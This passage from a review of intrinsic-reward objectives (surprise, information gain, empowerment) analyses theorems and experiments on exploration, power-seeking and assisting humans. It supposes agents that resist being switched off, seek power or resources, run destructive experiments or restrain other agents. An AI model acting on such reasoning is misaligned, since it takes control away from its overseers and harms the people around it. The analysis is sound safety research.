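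They then gave the agents more steps and checked whether each could imitate a fixed set of six three-step policies with errors of at most 0.02. The table shows how many of the 22 collections each agent succeeded in.

| What the policy optimises | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest imitation error | 4 | 16 |
| Average imitation error | 4 | 14 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Information gain | 5 | 8 |
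| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 | 4 |

With four steps, the two ordinary rewards for belief change, the Brier reward and information gain, did slightly better than the objectives designed for the test, but with five steps they did clearly worse. Under a stricter limit of 0.01, the Brier reward almost closed the five-step gap, with 9 collections against 9 and 10 for the two objectives based on imitation errors, while information gain had 6. In an earlier benchmark of how well agents could answer yes-or-no questions about the world, the new approach tied with the Brier reward five times, lost five times and never won. The approach failed a standard the researchers had set in advance. They designed the later comparisons after looking at the cases, and they don't claim a general advantage.

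### Unlikely worlds and lost opportunities

The conclusion about the alarm depends on requiring small errors in every world, however improbable. After 20 silent observations, an agent that skipped the inspection gives odds of about a million to one against the alarm ever ringing, so it believes it has almost nothing left to learn. The error of ½ occurs only in worlds where the alarm rings after the agent has stopped listening, and the agent considers those worlds less likely the longer it listens.

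If errors count only on average, weighted by the prior, every policy in the alarm environment explores equally well, including one that plays with the display forever. Viteri and colleagues prove that if one policy can imitate another in this average sense, and their total information gains are equal and finite, then the second can also imitate the first. By this standard, undiscounted information gain scores policies in the alarm environment correctly, and maximising an objective that favours the display loses no evidence.

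The argument for the stricter standard is that the prior may be wrong. Suppose such alarms typically ring after thousands of steps. The agent that trusted its prior would be confidently mistaken, while the inspection gives the right answer whatever the true delays are. The better standard depends on how much a designer trusts the agent's initial beliefs, though the two standards agree when there are finitely many worlds. The case against rewarding surprise doesn't depend on the alarm example, because the surprise-seeking agent that never opens the box in the room of devices has missed evidence under both standards.

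The criterion is much less strict about when the agent collects evidence. Evidence from the first step counts the same as evidence from the millionth, so meeting the criterion would do little for an agent with a short life. The criterion also values all evidence equally, so an agent facing a million sealed boxes with unrelated bits would have to open every one to explore completely.

A second premise is that opportunities lost at the start should count. The theorem that Orseau and colleagues proved for their knowledge-seeking agent applies only to what happens from the agent's present situation onward. An agent that has chosen three of the four bits easily meets a forward-looking standard, because nothing it can still do would reveal the fourth. Comparing policies from the first step takes the lost bit into account.

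This criterion does not penalise an agent for its initial ignorance, because a policy counts as dominated only if another policy, starting with no more knowledge, would have collected better evidence. Where every first step makes some evidence unavailable, as with the two bits, no policy is dominated.

### Optimal policies and learning agents

All these results concern policies that maximise an objective exactly. An agent in training may never find such a policy, and it may learn things from its failed attempts that it would never learn by following the optimal policy. If the designer could restart the alarm machine between attempts, for instance, an agent that settled on the display would probably have inspected the machine several times first. The theorems therefore don't predict how well an agent explores during training.

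Simulations of agents that learn as they go gave partly different results. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) generated environments that varied in size, randomness and the connections between places. The agents estimated the results of their actions from experience, used those estimates to recalculate the value of each action, and usually chose the one with the highest value. Each agent sought one of six intrinsic rewards, including surprise, information gain, empowerment and novelty.

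With few exceptions, information gain was best both for finding every state and for building an accurate model of the environment. Novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. An agent that combined the two came close to the best performance on all three measures in every class of environment and also collected task rewards well. However, the ranking of the rewards depended heavily on the environment and on the measure of success. Like the theorems, these results support information gain as a way to learn about the world, but Gruaz and colleagues also point out an advantage of novelty that an analysis of evidence alone doesn't capture. In a world that changes, an agent that keeps revisiting every place may notice changes that an agent that has finished learning would miss.

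The theoretical paper is also an early example of mathematics produced largely with AI. Viteri and colleagues disclose that AI assistants, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and several Claude models, contributed throughout, from framing the problem and formulating claims to the proofs and experiments. AI also wrote versions of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. The researchers take responsibility for any errors. They point out that a checked proof about a reward formula doesn't show that the formula matches the published method it is meant to represent, so a person still has to compare the two. The main arguments about the alarm and the four bits are short enough to check by hand.

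## What a capable agent pursuing these objectives would do

Most of the agents described so far could only choose among existing devices, but a more capable agent could build its own. Suppose the agent in the room of devices could spend 100 steps assembling a screen with a million independently random black or white pixels, receiving no reward in the meantime. Each look at the finished screen would give the agent a million bits of surprise. Even with a discount factor of 0.9, this plan has an expected return of about 266 bits, compared with 30 for watching the existing TV.

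Once the screen is running, a surprise-seeking agent could increase its reward only by keeping the screen running or making it larger. It would need electricity and spare parts, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching the screen off. This argument assumes that the agent can plan and build well enough to do this, and that no other reward outweighs the surprise. The second assumption often fails because designers usually add a surprise reward to a task reward.

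### Experiments that can't be undone

An agent rewarded for information gain gains nothing from the giant screen, but it also has no reason to protect what it studies. Suppose it can learn the bit in the sealed box either by crushing the box in one step or by picking the lock in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent crushes the box, because crushing it is worth 1 bit and picking the lock is worth 0.81.

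If the box held a second bit that crushing would destroy, picking the lock would be worth 1.62 bits and the agent would leave the box intact. It therefore preserves things only for what it can still learn from them. In a complicated world, that may protect a great deal for a long time, since the agent can learn more from a living forest than from a burnt one. But the protection ends when the agent has learned what it can, or when a destructive experiment offers more information than the agent could otherwise get from everything the experiment would rule out. The agent also avoids experiments that would kill it, since it could learn nothing afterward, unless one is expected to yield more information than the rest of its life would.

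### Curiosity and traps

Agents that explore to earn a task reward face a related danger. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible. They define value as expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the gap between its value and the best value possible from its present situation goes to zero with probability 1. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average gap over time has to go to zero.

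The theorem's one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. Then, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

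The proof relies on the agent never being able to rule out that repeating a dangerous action will lead to maximum reward. Suppose a lever has a 1% chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing, and the agent has pulled it 50 times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximum reward forever after the 51st pull. An agent that never pulled the lever again would fall short in that environment, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls, so the agent keeps pulling. Its chance of surviving 1,000 pulls is about 0.004%. The proof needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward would lose almost nothing by leaving the lever alone.

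Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose the ability to destroy itself only by losing much of its ability to act. The label is less precise than the theorem, since the second outcome also includes an agent that has made itself extremely hard to destroy. But the theorem covers any event, including an irreversible accident that harms other people.

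For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker, because an event counts as accessible only if opportunities for it keep making up a positive share of the agent's time. The results apply even without the No Heaven assumption to BayesExp and Inq, two known asymptotically optimal agents that explore by seeking information gain. They do not cover an agent that seeks only information, because such an agent misses no reward by leaving the lever alone once it has nothing more to learn from it.

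The premise most open to question is that an agent should do well in every computable environment. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it, so he was not asymptotically optimal. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, can also stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time, if ever, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failure at step 100, trying again has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying, which may mean missing a reward but also means it stops taking risks.

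Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor and stops asking for help. In a simple simulated world with irreversible outcomes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Using information gain to decide when to ask for help is much safer than using it to choose experiments, but the guarantee concerns reward, so safety still depends on a mentor who doesn't take catastrophic risks.

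### Empowerment and power

An empowerment maximiser would try to stay alive and gain tools, money and access to new places, because all of these tend to widen its influence. This resembles instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different goals would find the same means useful, including resources and continued existence. But an empowerment maximiser would seek power for its own sake rather than as a means to some other goal.

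Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the means a formal definition. They imagine drawing a reward function R at random and asking how well an agent could do from a state s if it acted optimally. Averaging over reward functions gives

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the best possible return. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, over which the agent has no control, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

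The table compares POWER with empowerment for an agent that can move to any of several places and then stay there forever. The places' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Places the agent can choose | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 19.93 bits |

POWER and empowerment both rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off because the best of 1,000 places is already almost as good as a place can be. Empowerment gains another bit each time the number of options doubles, so an agent that maximises it always has a reason to seek more options.

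Empowerment and POWER can also rank places differently. In the earlier example with two reliable destinations and three unreliable ones, the reliable pair had more empowerment, 1 bit against 0.66. With the rewards used in the table, the unreliable three have slightly more POWER, 0.675 against 0.667. POWER depends on which reward functions count as likely, and a distribution that rewards only being switched off would give the most POWER to an agent that is off. Empowerment needs no such distribution, but it depends on the agent's sensors and horizon.

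Turner and colleagues then prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions seek POWER. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or stay on and choose among three other permanent states. If the agent is very patient and the rewards are random and independent, shutting down is best only a quarter of the time. This is because any reward function that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for any of the other three states. The theorem concerns optimal policies, which a trained agent may not have. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, extends the theory to learned policies.

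Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments of this kind run together three different claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may forgo power that would help it achieve some of them if seeking that power conflicts with others.

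This objection is much weaker against an agent whose only goal is empowerment. The second claim is true of it by definition, and it has no other values to hold it back. The third claim is less certain. An agent with a short horizon and narrow sensors might stay at the panel of twenty lamps described earlier and never harm anyone. One that looked years ahead and could observe much of the world would gain from controlling much of it. Thorstad's point applies again if empowerment is only a small part of an agent's reward, provided the other parts rule out the harmful ways of gaining power.

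An empowerment maximiser may also have a reason to restrain others. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) extend empowerment to groups by treating everyone else's actions as noise in an agent's control over its own future, so an agent gains empowerment when others interfere less. They simulated two motorised pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon, each maximising its influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, using the tendon to hold the weaker one down. Pendulums of similar strength could both reach upright, but each usually had less empowerment than a dominant one. The result shows that an empowerment maximiser can restrain another, but the tendon made interference unavoidable, so it doesn't show how often this would happen among agents that could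 keep apart.

### Does an ideal agent maximise empowerment anyway?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a stronger claim: power-seeking is built into AIXI, even apart from its usefulness for earning reward. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. They write variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that uses a learned approximation, as

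variational empowerment = I(actions; later history) − D(π* ‖ ζ)

with the divergence added up over the steps of the plan. As the agent learns, its behaviour approaches the optimal policy and the divergence goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises its variational empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because removing the divergence makes the estimate accurate but doesn't increase the mutual information that the agent is estimating. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent permanently disconnects the lamp. The optimal policy disconnects it, and Self-AIXI learns to do the same. The divergence falls to zero, but the agent's empowerment over the light also falls, from 1 bit to 0.

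Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence to the original Self-AIXI objective with a weight, λ, and setting λ to zero recovers the original. They give λ as positive in one place and negative in another, and with a positive λ their rule favours actions that the agent overrates. The rule also requires the optimal policy, which is what the agent is trying to find. Their paper has no experiments, and it assumes that computation is unlimited and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. An agent with an added empowerment bonus would seek control for its own sake, but the argument doesn't show that AIXI has such a bonus, and AIXI's reasons for seeking power remain instrumental.

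### Penalising an agent's own empowerment

If empowerment leads to power-seeking, a designer could subtract it from the task reward:

r = task reward − c × empowerment

The constant c sets the size of the penalty. With this penalty, an agent sent to fetch medicine from a locked cupboard would have a reason to return the key afterwards. But it would also have a reason not to pick up the key at all, and if c were large enough, it would not fetch the medicine.

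More seriously, an agent can reduce its influence by destroying the things it could influence. Smashing the panel of twenty lamps would lower its empowerment by up to 20 bits. Penalising only effective empowerment would let an agent accumulate any amount of power without penalty as long as its actions were predictable, because its effective empowerment would then be zero.

A designer could instead penalise influence over everything except the parts of the world the task requires. This would let the agent use the key, but the designer would have to list what the agent may affect, which is much of the difficulty the penalty was meant to avoid.

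### Helping a person without knowing their goal

Designers can also reward an AI for a human's empowerment. An assistant usually has to infer what someone wants, and it may infer wrongly. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead train an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions. They measure this influence as the mutual information between the person's current action and the state at a random later time, summed over the interaction with discounting. The measure uses the person's actual behaviour, so it is a form of effective empowerment.

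The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates this in much the same way as EELMA, the method described earlier for evaluating language-model agents. It learns two scores for how well a later state fits the present situation. Both account for the assistant's action, but only one also accounts for the person's. The difference between the scores is the assistant's reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises.

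Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of this empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward, so more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for that average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable, and the person tends to choose better actions more often. Because the guarantee is an average over possible goals, an assistant could satisfy it while obstructing the one goal a particular person has.

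In a grid world, the assistant moved blocks out of a simulated person's way. With two blocks, ESR eventually did about as well as an earlier empowerment method, AvE, but learned more slowly. With more blocks, ESR did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The researchers also used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare meals together. The table gives average rewards in three kitchens.

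| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one game, the ESR assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then followed the partner's lead and added another. A different pot was nearly full, and finishing that dish might have been quicker.

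The partners were programs trained to imitate people, so these results don't show how real people would respond. The method also works poorly for people whose intentions are fixed. Someone who always makes tea when she enters the kitchen has no effective empowerment at that moment, so an assistant would get no reward for bringing her the kettle. In a more serious example from Myers and colleagues, a family with a child has fewer options for holidays, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children.

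### Is empowering people nearly enough?

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, argues that a safe AI could simply empower us, without needing a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more health, wealth and knowledge. He claims that, for a wide range of values, planning for a person's power and planning for that person's values converge on the same actions as the discount factor approaches 1. A selfish AI and an altruistic one would then differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximised.

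In experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, an assistant maximised the choices available to another agent. It opened a door for the other agent without knowing its goal. With a short horizon, however, the assistant blocked the other agent's way into a tunnel that had few options but led to a large reward. With a longer horizon, it stepped aside.

The claim about long horizons is the weakest step. Turner and colleagues' theorems support the idea that different goals favour keeping options open at first, but those options eventually have to be used. Suppose a hallway leads to four rooms whose doors lock permanently behind anyone who enters. A person wants to be in one particular room and gets a reward of 1 for every step she spends there. Entering it is worth 99 with a discount factor of 0.99, and 999 with a discount factor of 0.999. Her empowerment is highest in the hallway, so an assistant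 that maximises it keeps her there, where she gets no reward, and she loses more as the horizon gets longer.

Without the locks, the conflict almost disappears. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty from either of two places to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two places differs by at most 1 − γ. A far-sighted assistant (γ close to 1) judging by POWER would therefore have almost no reason either to keep the person out of her room or to take her there.

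Readers of the essay raised versions of this problem. Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another commenter noted that people sometimes give up options on purpose, as when tourists go deep underwater in a submarine or protesters let others tie them to a tree. The commenter also described an AvE experiment with a lunar landing game, where too much weight on the player's empowerment made the automatic copilot hover instead of landing.

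Cannell replied that the game was too short. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would be the empowering choice. He accepts that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why the title includes "almost", and he suggests learning their short-term values separately. This is a large concession, because someone must then decide where the short term ends. The assistant hoards on the person's behalf if that boundary is too early, and relies mostly on learned values if it is too late.

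The disagreement was sharpest over death. A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what the AI would do if she decided to end her life after 500 good years. Cannell answered that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide. He imagined a happy man made suicidal by a brain tumour, and argued that the man's earlier self would want someone to intervene. This argument is strong for the tumour case but doesn't address a considered decision by someone who is well. Another commenter pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia. On having children, Cannell thought it plausible that such an AI would want people to become software and reduce the biological population. He treats this as a continuation of existing trends, while Myers and colleagues treat a similar conflict as a risk of the objective.

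Others worried that the AI would change people to make them more powerful. Making someone hungrier for power might raise their empowerment, just as gathering resources for them might. Cannell replied that the AI would have to preserve the person's identity, and that a superhuman AI could create wealth more easily by itself than by altering anyone. The first reply relies on a definition of identity that the empowerment formula doesn't contain.

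One commenter imagined forcing a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts their every action and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence but could not use it to get anything they wanted. Cannell's essay suggests a partial answer: counting only influence that a person could realistically plan to use. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us billions in cryptocurrency, for example, but we can't work out which one. But measuring usable influence requires a model of what the person knows and might try to do, and empowerment was appealing partly because it seemed to need no such model.

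### Whose empowerment?

Helping one person can also reduce what others can do. In a second pendulum experiment by Shah and colleagues, one pendulum maximised the other's empowerment instead of its own. The other could then reach the upright position with much less strength than before. In a simulated flock of 100, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader gained empowerment and moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another and lost their own freedom of direction.

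Myers and colleagues warn that designers must choose whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an agent that disempowers a chosen target, such as a political opponent. Cannell suggests empowering humanity as a whole, perhaps by treating everyone as one coordinated agent, but isn't sure this would work.

Maximising people's joint empowerment can favour inequality. Suppose an AI could give one person 10 bits of influence and another none, or give each of them 4 bits. If their actions have separate effects, their joint empowerment is the sum, which is 10 bits in the first case and 8 in the second, so an AI that maximised it would choose the first. An AI that maximised the smaller share would choose the equal split. We can't use mutual information to decide which rule is right, because that is a question about fairness.
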